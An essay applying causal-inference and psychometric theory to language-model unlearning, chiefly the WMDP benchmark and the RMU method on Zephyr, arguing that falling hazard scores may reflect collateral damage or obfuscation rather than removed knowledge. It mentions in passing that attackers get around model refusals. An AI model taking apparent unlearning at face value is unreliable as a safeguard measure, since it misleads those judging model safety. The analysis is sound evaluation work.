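# Fat-handed interventions in the unlearning and editing of language models

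## Removing one ability to learn what a test measures

Philosophers and statisticians who study causation call a manipulation fat-handed when it directly changes variables besides its target. This is common in work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can alter a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge or gives a new answer about one fact, but the alteration often disturbs other abilities as well. If a test score then falls, researchers cannot easily tell which of the altered abilities caused the drop.

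In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make Zephyr-7B, an openly available model, forget knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Zephyr's score on their hazardous-biology test fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a separate test of broad academic and professional knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

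The two pairs of numbers do not establish that the treatment removed the hazardous knowledge and almost nothing else, though that is the natural reading. Nor do they establish that the hazard test measures hazardous knowledge, which a researcher might infer because the score dropped when the knowledge was removed. Both conclusions assume that the treatment changed what its designers meant it to change, and that this change alone lowered the score.

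### How researchers make a model forget

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows a chosen body of knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy law, and most early methods tried to erase particular records or facts, while Li and colleagues wanted to erase a whole domain. Knowledge editing, a closely related technique, changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer on a single fact, such as the name of a country's president after an election.

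A model can have a fact without showing it, and might then still supply the fact if a user asks cleverly enough, which a model that has lost the fact cannot do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three of the model's layers.

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set holds the texts or questions whose knowledge the developer wants to remove. The retain set holds other texts, which the developer uses during unlearning to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers they had used as sources for their test questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

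Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model reads. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer to work on. They then train the other copy to make the following quantity small:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

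L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Here M(t) is the chosen layer's activation at token t, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the activations must move along it, and α weights the retain term. Training pushes activations on hazardous text toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing. It also penalises any drift from the original activations on retain text.

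The developers want to remove knowledge, but the forget term acts on texts. A paper on reconstructing a virus also contains ordinary cell biology, laboratory vocabulary and English grammar, and the forget term pushes on every token in it, including "the". Only the retain term protects the harmless content, and only to the extent that this content also appears in the retain set. Li and colleagues had gathered retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts but did not use them, because RMU worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts. With similar texts, the model tended to relearn what it was losing. The Zephyr run therefore protected general prose much more than it protected the harmless biology closest to the target.

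### What the two tests contain

The hazard test is part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. WMDP is a proxy because a public list of questions about building weapons would itself help people build them. The writers therefore asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. The biology questions cover topics such as past bioweapons and bioterrorism, research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, protocols for reconstructing viruses, and assays that measure a virus's characteristics.

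MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 school, university and professional subjects that researchers commonly use to measure broad knowledge. Its subjects include virology and computer security, so a benchmark used to check that other knowledge survives unlearning also covers subjects closely related to the knowledge being removed. The average score can hide large losses in a few subjects. If each subject counts equally, a one-point fall in the average could mean a loss of one point in every subject, or of about 28 points in each of two subjects and none in the other 55.

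### What it takes for a test to measure something

Researchers infer a model's hazardous biology knowledge from its answers to questions rather than observing it directly. Psychologists call an attribute inferred this way a "construct". *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The definition also applies to models if "people" is replaced with "models". Hazardous biology knowledge is then the construct for the biology part of WMDP, and general knowledge is the construct for MMLU.

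Cronbach and Meehl proposed using theory to judge whether a test reflects the construct it is supposed to. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts which other measurements an anxiety test should correlate with and which it should not, and we can have some confidence in a test that fits the pattern. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom thought this missed the main point. In his 2003 dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, he argued that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *The concept of validity*, a journal article he published with Mellenbergh and van Heerden the following year, gives the same account. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature is real and changes in it make the reading change.

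Much of Borsboom's case consists of examples where a test correlates with an attribute but does not measure it. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of the lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the size of the discharge and its distance, but someone who records the thunder has not measured the light. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Similarly, larger and better-trained language models tend to do better on almost every knowledge test, so WMDP and MMLU scores will tend to rise together from one model to the next. That correlation cannot show that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge in particular, rather than just whatever makes a model good at exams.

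Borsboom also distinguishes validity, a property a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test has it. His definition does not supply a method of validation, but it suggests one. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) summarizes an account of causation that many philosophers of science now use, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided that Y changes only because X did. Combined with Borsboom's definition, this account implies that the ideal validity test is to change the attribute, leave everything else alone, and see whether the score moves.

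Psychologists can seldom do that, since they can't remove a student's knowledge of French and then repeat the exam. Cronbach and Meehl already regarded a retest after a deliberate intervention as stronger evidence than a retest after uncontrolled experiences. They cited the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who had found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He concluded that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. His argument is very similar to the one in the Zephyr case, because both infer what a test measures from damage that lowers the score on that test but not on another.

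The experiment looks far cleaner with a language model. A researcher can copy the model, alter the copy, and test both on the same questions, without fatigue or memory of earlier testing affecting the results. Unlearning seems to remove one attribute from an otherwise unchanged subject, which Porteus could only approximate.

### The pill and the expectation

Whether it offers this depends on the word "otherwise". An operation on the brain may alter patience or attention along with planning, and a maze may require those too. Medicine has a more familiar version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but they recover faster because receiving a treatment has a placebo effect. The experimenter freely decided who would take the drug, but giving someone a pill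 changes their expectations as well as their body chemistry, and here the expectations, rather than the drug, caused the faster recovery.

The same thing can happen without a pill. In an example from the textbook chapter *Improvement due to nonspecific effects of intervention*, a person with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, may communicate better because a sympathetic professional pays attention to them, whatever the therapy itself contributes. To learn what the drug or therapy itself does, an experimenter needs a surgical intervention, one that changes its target and affects everything else only through that target. The next section gives the exact conditions.

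Unlearning can change several things in a model at once, so Zephyr's 32-point drop has more than one possible explanation. The model may have lost hazardous facts. The training may instead have disrupted how the model processes any passage that resembles a virology paper, including the test questions, while leaving the facts in the weights. Or the model may have lost the ordinary technical vocabulary it needed to understand the questions. The steady MMLU score is evidence against a general breakdown in answering multiple-choice questions, because MMLU uses the same format. It has much less bearing on disrupted processing or lost vocabulary, which would mostly affect text similar to the forget set.

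The Zephyr run was also fat-handed in a more obvious way, because Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. They alternated training steps between the two forget sets, and the model's cybersecurity score on WMDP fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. This suited their goal of a model without either kind of knowledge. But anyone who wants to know what lowered the biology score has to separate the effects of two deliberate changes, as well as the accidental ones.

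Cronbach and Meehl recall a distinction that the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen drew about coaching for exams. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test gains credit as a measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improved the pupil's intellectual work in school, and loses credit if it improved only test-taking. The score rises by the same amount either way, so the investigator has to look outside the test to find out which has happened. The same problem arises in unlearning, where the score falls instead.

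### Whether there is one thing to remove

All of this assumes that "hazardous biology knowledge" is a single attribute, and Borsboom's first condition is that the attribute exist. Eronen doubts that most psychological concepts meet this condition. Patients who report impaired concentration may mean that their mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. These have different causes and effects, so a questionnaire score reflects one or another of them and never "impaired concentration" as such. The biology part of WMDP seems open to the same worry. Its boundaries come from a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take. That gives no particular reason to expect history of bioweapons and laboratory technique to form one unit inside a neural network, though someone might show that they do.

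Eronen describes a less demanding rival tradition, the argument-based view, in which validity is a matter of degree and belongs to a particular use of a test. Intelligence scores can be fairly valid for predicting school results even if no single thing called intelligence produces them. This view may well be enough for ranking ordinary models by how worrying they are. It fits unlearning poorly, because a correlation found among unmodified models may not hold after an intervention. A barometer predicts storms, for example, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, if unlearning lowers a WMDP score without removing the hazardous knowledge, the score can stop predicting danger. So for unlearning, the question of what causes the score seems unavoidable, even for people who find Borsboom's definition too strict elsewhere.

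### Why safety depends on the answer

The safety case for unlearning depends on the knowledge being gone. Developers mainly protect their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers have found many ways around refusals. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model is safer because an attacker who gets around its refusals still can't obtain the dangerous knowledge. They don't take a high WMDP score to show that a model is dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows, but they take a low score to show that it probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but for an unlearned model it holds only if the score fell because the model lost the knowledge.

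A treatment can also remove too much. Li and colleagues tried to write questions mainly about offensive knowledge, because a model that forgets biosafety protocols is worse for everyone, and they accept that unlearning "inherently reduces model capabilities". Where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, they suggest that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the full one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This works best for people who know what the public model is missing. A schoolteacher preparing a lesson on vaccines would have no reason to apply for the full model, and may not notice that the public one's answers have got worse.

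## What counts as a surgical intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation shows how a variable depends on its direct causes, with an extra term for whatever the description leaves out. For a language model taking a hazard test, three equations are enough to start with:

X = f(T, U_X)

G = g(T, U_G)

Y = h(X, G, U_Y)

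X is the model's hazardous knowledge, G is its general ability, and Y is its score on the hazard test. T is the training that produced both X and G. The U terms stand for everything else, such as luck in guessing.

Intervening on X, in Pearl's sense, means replacing the first equation with X = x₀ and leaving the other two unchanged. Training then has no influence on X, but it still determines G, and the model still turns knowledge and ability into answers as before. Pearl writes this as do(X = x₀). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that setting a variable differs from observing it, so in general P(Y | X = x₀) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₀)). For example, models that know little hazardous biology are mostly small models that know little about anything, so their low hazard scores partly reflect low G. If someone set X to the same low value in a large model, it would keep its G and would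 probably score higher.

The effect of hazardous knowledge on the score is then a difference between two scores:

effect = Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B

B is the background, which includes the model's other abilities. The formula must include B because the effect can depend on it. A model too weak to follow a four-option question scores about 25% whatever it knows. Removing its knowledge would not change its score, and the unchanged score would not be evidence against the test.

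Pearl assumes that the mechanisms behind the equations are autonomous, meaning that we could disrupt any one of them without disrupting the others. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, because a single training run adjusted the same weights to produce both X and G. We can write do(X = x₀) even if no change to the weights would achieve it.

We can sometimes predict the effect of an intervention that nobody can perform. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) discusses the philosopher James Woodward's example of doubling the distance to the moon. Perhaps nobody could do this without disturbing something else that affects the tides, but Newtonian mechanics still lets us work out what the tides would do if only the distance changed. No comparable theory predicts what the language model Zephyr would score if it lost its knowledge of hazardous biology and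 nothing else. Researchers have to update a real model and hope that the update comes close to removing only that knowledge.

### Woodward's four conditions

A real update has causes and side effects of its own. Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, therefore treats the intervention as an additional variable, I. He sets four conditions (M1 to M4 in the encyclopedia) that it must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y. For unlearning, I is the update to the model's weights.

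M1 requires the update (I) to be the only cause of what the model still knows (X). Once the update has happened, X must no longer depend on the model's training (T), so P(X | I, T) = P(X | I). A perfect eraser would meet this condition. RMU, which Li and colleagues used on Zephyr, probably doesn't, because the knowledge left over is likely to depend on how much the model knew to begin with.

M2 requires that I affect Y only through X (I → X → Y). The placebo effect violates this condition because treatment also affects recovery through the patient's expectations.

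M3 requires that no cause Z of the intervention I also affects Y by a route that avoids X. Copying the model rules out most such causes, because the updated copy and the untouched one share the same history. Researchers can reintroduce the problem, for example by trying twenty settings of an unlearning method and keeping the run with the lowest hazard score. The choice of update then depends partly on luck in the scoring, so the reported score will exaggerate what the update did.

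M4 requires I to leave unchanged every other cause of Y that is not on the path through X. Baumgartner and Drouet's *Identifying intervention variables* quotes Woodward's 2003 wording, which requires I to be statistically independent of those causes. Under that wording, a laboratory would also break the condition if it tested the original model with one prompt and the updated copy with another.

Now suppose that the update damages general ability along with hazardous knowledge. General ability helps on the hazard test, because a model has to read the question, understand its vocabulary and rule out poor options. There is then a route I → G → Y that avoids X, so M2 fails. M4 fails as well, because G is another cause of Y and has changed. If the score is roughly a weighted sum of the two, then

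ΔY = a·ΔX + b·ΔG

and the drop in the score equals a·ΔX only if b or ΔG is zero. Even a test with a = 0, on which hazardous knowledge makes no difference at all, would show a drop.

A fall in general ability does not always break M2. A model might get worse at ordinary biology because it used to reason from the hazardous facts it has now lost. The path is then I → X → G → Y, which goes through X, so the drop in the score is part of the total effect of losing the knowledge. A researcher would have to hold G fixed only to measure the direct effect of X. The MMLU score falls whether the damage to G goes through X or bypasses it, so the fall alone does not show whether M2 is broken.

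M2 can also fail when the model loses no ability or knowledge. If RMU only obfuscated Zephyr's knowledge, as Li and colleagues thought possible, then it changed h and left X unchanged. In Pearl's terms, the researchers replaced the third equation instead of the first.

So whether an update meets the conditions depends on causal facts about the update, which researchers have to establish first. Baumgartner and Drouet imagine a researcher who gives patients an antidepressant to learn whether depression causes insomnia. The researcher can conclude little from the result until another study has established whether the drug affects sleep directly. They also describe the nineteenth-century dispute between Pasteur and Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously. Experimenters heated air, filtered it through cotton or passed it through sulphuric acid to kill any germs in it. Much of the argument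 was about whether these treatments also destroyed some lifeless ingredient that Pouchet's side believed could give rise to life.

Woodward points out that none of this requires knowing beforehand whether X causes Y, so the procedure need not be circular. But we do need to know that the intervention I changed X. In a drug trial, a nurse can watch the patient swallow the pill, but nobody can directly observe the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. The obvious way to check is the hazard test, but its validity is what is in question. Validating WMDP by unlearning therefore requires separate evidence that the knowledge is gone.

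### Soft, fat-handed and ambiguous interventions

People who call an intervention imprecise may mean that it is soft, fat-handed or ambiguous. These faults are worth separating because they do different amounts of harm and have different remedies.

A soft intervention shifts its target without fixing the target's value. Eberhardt and Scheines use income as an example in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. Assigning people's incomes by lottery would be a hard intervention, because education and family background would no longer affect what anyone earned. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year would be a soft one, because people with more education would still tend to earn more. Formally, a hard intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with P(X | I), and a soft one replaces it with P(X | causes of X, I). Softness violates only M1. An unlearning method that halved whatever each model knew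 would be a soft intervention.

This fault is often tolerable. Eberhardt and Scheines consider researchers who want to discover all the causal links among N variables and have measured every common cause. If they can intervene independently on many variables at once, soft interventions can reveal the whole structure in a single experiment. Hard interventions can take up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, because each one hides the links leading into its target by cutting them. But soft interventions need larger samples, and they leave in place any correlation that comes from an unmeasured common cause.

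A fat-handed intervention violates M2. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, give the example of a change in diet meant to show how calories affect body mass. The new diet also changes vitamin intake, which affects body mass too. They treat fat-handedness as a matter of degree. A short course of cognitive training might affect someone's later career mainly through cognitive skills, whereas an extra year of school also brings new teachers and friends. Eberhardt and Scheines exclude "fat-hand" interventions, a phrase that the machine-learning researchers Eaton and Murphy also used in 2007. Such interventions produce correlated changes in two variables, and the single-experiment result need not hold for them.

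Ambiguity is a fault in the choice of variable, and even a flawless intervention can suffer from it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate it with total cholesterol, which is made up of HDL, which helps prevent heart disease, and LDL, which helps cause it. They invent these figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
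| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Given the other numbers in the example, about 48% of the population has heart disease. A drug that brought everyone's total to Medium could reduce this to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which component it changed. A randomized trial would give a clear result for the drug tested, but its data would not show that another drug could reach the same total with the opposite result.

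Whether a variable is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version in which only total cholesterol affects heart disease. Every way of setting it to Medium then gives the same 30% risk of heart disease. But the effect on a different disease, one that HDL causes, still varies with the method.

The MMLU average is like total cholesterol, since different losses across its 57 subjects can produce the same one-point fall. Suppose, for illustration, that each point lost in virology or college biology lowers the hazard score by 0.3 points and that the other subjects have no effect. A one-point fall in the average then lowers the hazard score by 0.6 points if all subjects share the loss equally, by about 17 points if it is all in virology and college biology, and by nothing if it is all in law and world history. "The effect of losing one point of MMLU" would have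 a single value only if every subject affected the hazard score equally, which is unlikely for a biology test. For the same reason, two models with equal MMLU averages may differ considerably in the abilities that the hazard test draws on.

Hazardous knowledge may well be ambiguous too. One update could remove the history of bioweapons programmes, and another the protocols for reconstructing viruses. Both might lower the WMDP score by the same amount, but the resulting models would not be equally dangerous.

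Dong uses a dispute about obesity to show why the diagnosis matters. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that reducing obesity through exercise and reducing it through diet would lead to different death rates, and concluded that interventions on obesity are not well defined. Dong replies that the difference might come entirely from side effects, since exercise may benefit people apart from any weight they lose. In that case, researchers could try to measure the side effect and subtract it. But if body fat itself harms people through several quite different pathways, subtraction won't help, and researchers may need to replace obesity with finer variables.

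The same two explanations are possible when two unlearning methods seem to remove equal amounts of hazardous knowledge but leave different hazard scores. One method may have done more damage to general ability, which researchers can measure and try to correct for. Or the methods may have removed different mixtures of the skills grouped under "hazardous knowledge", and researchers then have to split the construct. Dong also suspects that an intervention that breaks two or more of the conditions is unlikely to be usable in practice, which is discouraging for unlearning because it looks both soft and fat-handed.

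### Eronen's case against psychological interventions

*Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that interventions in psychology are also likely to be "both fat-handed and soft", and that nobody has the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions. The philosopher John Campbell had already argued that interventions on mental states can't be hard, because a belief that didn't depend on a person's earlier beliefs and experiences would be so detached from the rest of their mind that one could doubt whether the same person held it.

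Eronen published a fuller version of the argument in 2020, and Eronen and Bringmann (2021) restate much of it in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*. The argument begins with the point that experimenters cannot directly change a single thought or feeling. They have to use instructions, tasks or other outside stimuli, which are too imprecise to change one thing at a time. For example, it is currently impossible to make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety.

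Psychological interventions are probably fat-handed, and it is hard to tell how fat-handed they are. Psychologists observe mental states only indirectly, through self-reports or behaviour, so they can't readily check which states an intervention changed.

Eronen and Bringmann apply this to research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people first resist eating cookies and then work on a difficult puzzle. If they do worse on the puzzle than other people, the experimenters infer that the first task used up self-control. But resisting cookies may also annoy people or reduce their motivation, and either could hurt their performance. In another common version, people cross out letters according to complicated rules. When Wimmer and colleagues tested this task in 2019, they found no evidence that it affected self-control, the intervention's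 intended target.

Finally, Eronen argues that a causal finding about a group does not justify conclusions about what happens inside any one member. Experimenters can't observe the same person at the same moment both with and without a treatment, so they compare groups and rely on other differences between the groups averaging out.

Eronen and Bringmann say the argument does not apply to experiments on external causes, such as drugs, teaching materials or sounds, because an experimenter can control those directly. It also does not cover cases where an intervention changes two things because one is part of the other, which they treat as a separate issue.

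### How much of this applies to language models

The exemption for external causes also applies to models. The finding that RMU lowered Zephyr's WMDP score is as secure as the result of a good drug trial. Eronen's argument casts doubt only on the further claim that the score fell because the model lost hazardous knowledge.

Researchers can compare a model with its own altered copy, which largely avoids the problem of comparing different individuals. They can also apply the same treatment to different models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), for instance, keeps the data and unlearning algorithms the same and changes only the model.

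The measurement problem is smaller for language models, because researchers can ask a model any number of questions before and after changing it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs the original and altered models on large banks of prompts, proposes hypotheses about how their behaviour differs, and tests those hypotheses. The cases include a Llama 3 model after ten successive factual edits and a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. But a model's answers are still indirect evidence of what it knows, much as a self-report is indirect evidence of a mood, and a search can only find damage that its prompts bring out.

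Researchers can directly set any weight in a model to any value, whatever training had made it, and can list every number that changed. As an intervention on the weights, an unlearning update is hard and exact by Pearl's standard. But Woodward's conditions concern particular variables, and here the variables of interest are hazardous knowledge and a test score. An update that is surgical with respect to the weights can therefore still be fat-handed with respect to what the model knows.

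Researchers would need to know which weights hold which knowledge before they could use a list of changed weights to work out what a model had lost. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a testbed for unlearning methods, describes the lack of this information as a problem for everyone who tries to locate knowledge in a model or remove it from a particular place. It cites work by Hase and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, who found that targeting the weights that localization methods pick out does not explain why editing or unlearning succeeds. A researcher therefore could not tell from a complete list of the weights that RMU changed in Zephyr whether the model had lost the protocol for reconstructing a virus or the meaning of the word "assay".

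Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables behind a pattern of correlated scores. One could use it to look for constructs in many models' scores on many tests, but Eronen warns that quite different causal structures can fit the same scores equally well. For example, people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. A single general ability could lie behind all the scores, or several separate abilities could strengthen one another as a child develops. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, and it would have the same difficulty with models.

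The *LACUNA* testbed fixes where knowledge will be stored before the model sees the data, so researchers can judge an unlearning method against a known location. *LACUNA* rejects the alternative of treating another method's claims about where knowledge is stored as the truth. It calls this circular, because the comparison would only show whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong. However, researchers know the location only for knowledge they planted themselves, not for knowledge that a model picked up during ordinary training, such as virology.

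## What follows when one intervention moves two scores

Researchers have no record of where a model stores the virology it learned in ordinary training, so they judge an unlearning update mainly by test scores. A drop on the general test shows some of the collateral damage. It can also help researchers estimate how much of the drop on the hazard test came from that damage, but only with assumptions that go beyond the scores.

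Let H be the model's hazardous knowledge, which the last section called X, and let G be its general ability. An update changes them by ΔH and ΔG. If both tests respond to both constructs, and respond in proportion, then the last section's equation for the hazard score needs a companion for the general score:

change in hazard score = a·ΔH + b·ΔG

change in general score = c·ΔH + d·ΔG

An ideal hazard test would have b = 0, meaning that general ability didn't affect its score, but this is unlikely for any written test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 language models on 10 common benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores and was closely tied to all ten benchmarks. Because the analysis compares different models, the factor may partly reflect their size and training rather than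 an ability that an update could damage.

Two constructs may be too few. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier three-factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues that fitted worse than social scientists normally accept. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) arrives at eight. More constructs would add unknowns, so a model with two is easier to work with.

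### A bound on what the lost knowledge explains

Suppose an update lowers the hazard score by 30 points and the general score by 6. Assume for now that hazardous knowledge does not affect the general score (c = 0), so the whole 6-point fall comes from a loss of general ability.

Let k = b/d be the number of points the hazard score falls for each point the general score falls when only general ability is lost. The loss of G then explains 6k points of the 30-point fall in the hazard score, and the loss of H explains the rest. A researcher who knows only an upper bound on k can substitute it into 30 − 6k to get the minimum number of points due to the loss of H. This minimum is 24 points if k is at most 1, and 18 if k is at most 2. If k could be as high as 5, the minimum is zero, and the update might have removed no hazardous knowledge.

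The argument depends on how large k could be. If the hazard test depends on general ability about as much as the general test does, k is near 1. It could be higher for a specialist test with long questions and difficult vocabulary. In the Zephyr run, MMLU fell by one point, so general damage could explain the whole 32.5-point drop on the hazard test only if k were 32.5. That value looks absurdly high if the damage was spread evenly over general ability.

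### Overlapping content and the floor at 25%

MMLU has questions on virology and computer security, so c is probably above zero, meaning that losing hazardous knowledge slightly lowers the general score. The bound still holds with this overlap, but it is lower than it needs to be. If 2 of the 6 points in the example came from lost hazardous knowledge, only 4 would come from lost general ability. With k = 2, the hazard test would then have lost 8 points through G and 22 through H, compared with the bound of 18.

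Overlap is a bigger problem when the update damages the part of general ability that the hazard test also uses. As in the last section, suppose that each point lost in virology or college biology lowers the hazard score by 0.3 points and that no other subject affects it. If all 57 subjects fall by 6 points, the hazard score falls by 3.6 points as a result, and at least 26.4 of its 30-point drop comes from H. The general score also falls by 6 points if every subject loses 5 and the two biology subjects each lose about 28 more. In that case, the biology losses lower the hazard score by about 20 points, which leaves only about 10 for H.

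On the same invented figures, Zephyr's one-point fall on MMLU could account for between 0 and about 17 of the 32.5 points. Even in the worst case, damage to general knowledge would leave about 15 points unexplained. But the value of k in that case is now unlikely rather than absurd, and the right value cannot be determined from the MMLU average.

The floor on test scores causes a separate problem. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes the usual goal as a model that does no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge. With four options, successful unlearning therefore takes the score to 25%, where the linear equations are least accurate.

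Suppose the hazard score fell from 55% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Losing the knowledge might have lowered the score by all 30 points on its own, and the damage to general ability might have lowered it by 12 on its own. Together they still lower it by 30, because the model is then only guessing. A researcher who subtracts 12 from 30 would attribute 18 points to the lost knowledge, although that loss alone would have lowered the score by 30.

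A floor on the general test causes a worse error, because it makes the update look cleaner than it was. A small model may already be guessing on some MMLU subjects, so further damage there can't lower its score. If the general score would have fallen by 10 points without the floor, the researcher in the example should subtract 20 points for k = 2. That leaves only 10 points the researcher can be sure of, rather than 18.

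### Why repeating the experiment is not enough

More experiments may not settle the value of k. One update gives two equations with six unknowns (a, b, c, d, ΔH and ΔG). Measuring H in hazard-test points and G in general-test points sets a and d to 1, but that still leaves four unknowns (b, c, ΔH and ΔG) for two equations.

A second update adds two equations, but it also adds two unknowns, the amounts by which it changed H and G. After n updates there are 2n equations and 2n + 2 unknowns, so the researcher is always two equations short, however many updates are made.

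Suppose a second update lowers the hazard score by 20 points and the general score by 12. With c = 0 and k = 0, the first update removed 30 points' worth of hazardous knowledge and the second removed 20. With c = 0 and k = 1, they removed 24 and 8 respectively. Both pairs of values fit all four score changes exactly.

Repetition does help if the researcher assumes that no update *adds* hazardous knowledge. The second update then limits k to at most 20/12, or about 1.7, because a larger k would mean that H had risen. It follows that at least 20 of the 30 points in the first update came from H. An update that damages general ability a lot and hazardous knowledge very little therefore helps bound k, even though the resulting model is unfit for release.

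Repeated updates can also rule out a single construct behind both tests. If there were one, every update would lower the two scores in the same ratio. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, derive this for linear measures and turn it into a statistical test that needs only two measures and three conditions, such as an original model and two updated ones. The invented updates have ratios of 5 to 1 and 5 to 3, so a single construct can't explain both scores unless noise or a floor accounts for the difference.

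VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their method to a five-item questionnaire on life satisfaction, which a single factor fits well by the usual standards. People who scored high on four of the items were less likely to die over the following four years. The fifth item, about whether they would change anything if they could live their life over, had almost no relation to mortality. Using data on 12,135 people, they rejected the hypothesis of a single underlying cause (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). Similarly, ten benchmark scores that rise and fall together across 156 language models may still respond quite differently when someone alters one of those models.

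### What whole distributions of scores can add

The count of equations uses only the change in each score. A researcher with many models could also use how the scores vary and correlate across them, and the mathematical results for that case are more favorable.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies measured variables that are linear mixtures of hidden ones. A researcher can recover the hidden variables and the causal links between them from untreated data plus, for each hidden variable, data from an intervention that hits that variable alone and cuts it off from its causes. In the worst case, the researcher needs all of this data.

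Different causal models can produce the same variances and covariance both before and after an intervention. One example has two hidden variables, two measured ones and an intervention on only the second hidden variable. In one model, the second hidden variable influences the first. In another, the two are independent and mix differently into the measurements. Both models give measured variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16 before the intervention, and variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7 after it. If H and G were the hidden variables, correlations between test scores could not show whether one depended on the other.

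Unlearning rarely affects only one thing, but a fat-handed intervention can still be useful in principle. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows each intervention to affect several hidden variables at once, without the researcher knowing which. With hard interventions, the researcher can still recover every hidden variable, apart from its scale and the order in which the variables are listed. With soft interventions, the researcher recovers each variable mixed with its causes.

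The result from Varici and colleagues applies only if the interventions differ enough in which constructs they hit. With two constructs, one update that hits both and another that hits only G would be enough. If every update hits both, the result doesn't apply, however many updates there are. Varici and colleagues also assume that interventions don't change how hidden variables are mixed into measurements. An update that disrupts how the model answers questions would break that assumption.

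Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tried a related method on real models in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). They treated scores on six benchmarks as linear mixtures of a few hidden capabilities. They compared large groups of publicly available models fine-tuned (trained further) from different base models, rather than deliberately damaging a model. Only five of the eight most common base models showed roughly the same pattern of scores, so the coefficients a, b, c and d may not carry over from one model to another.

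For four of the base models, Jin and colleagues found that the data fitted well with a causal chain in which general reasoning influences instruction-following, which influences advanced mathematics. However, their method can identify only a family of causal models that fit the data equally well. When they added two more base models, the factor they had interpreted as general reasoning became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following.

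### Tests that respond to one construct only

The missing equations have to come from knowledge about the tests or the updates. If the hazard test responded only to H and the general test only to G, b and c would be zero and each score would show the change in its own construct.

A researcher can easily bring c close to zero by leaving hazardous and neighbouring subjects out of the general test. The only unknown coefficient is then k, which can be calculated from one update that damages G and is known to spare H. For example, if that update lowered the general score by 5 and the hazard score by 10, k would be 2. Bringing b to zero is much harder with a written test.

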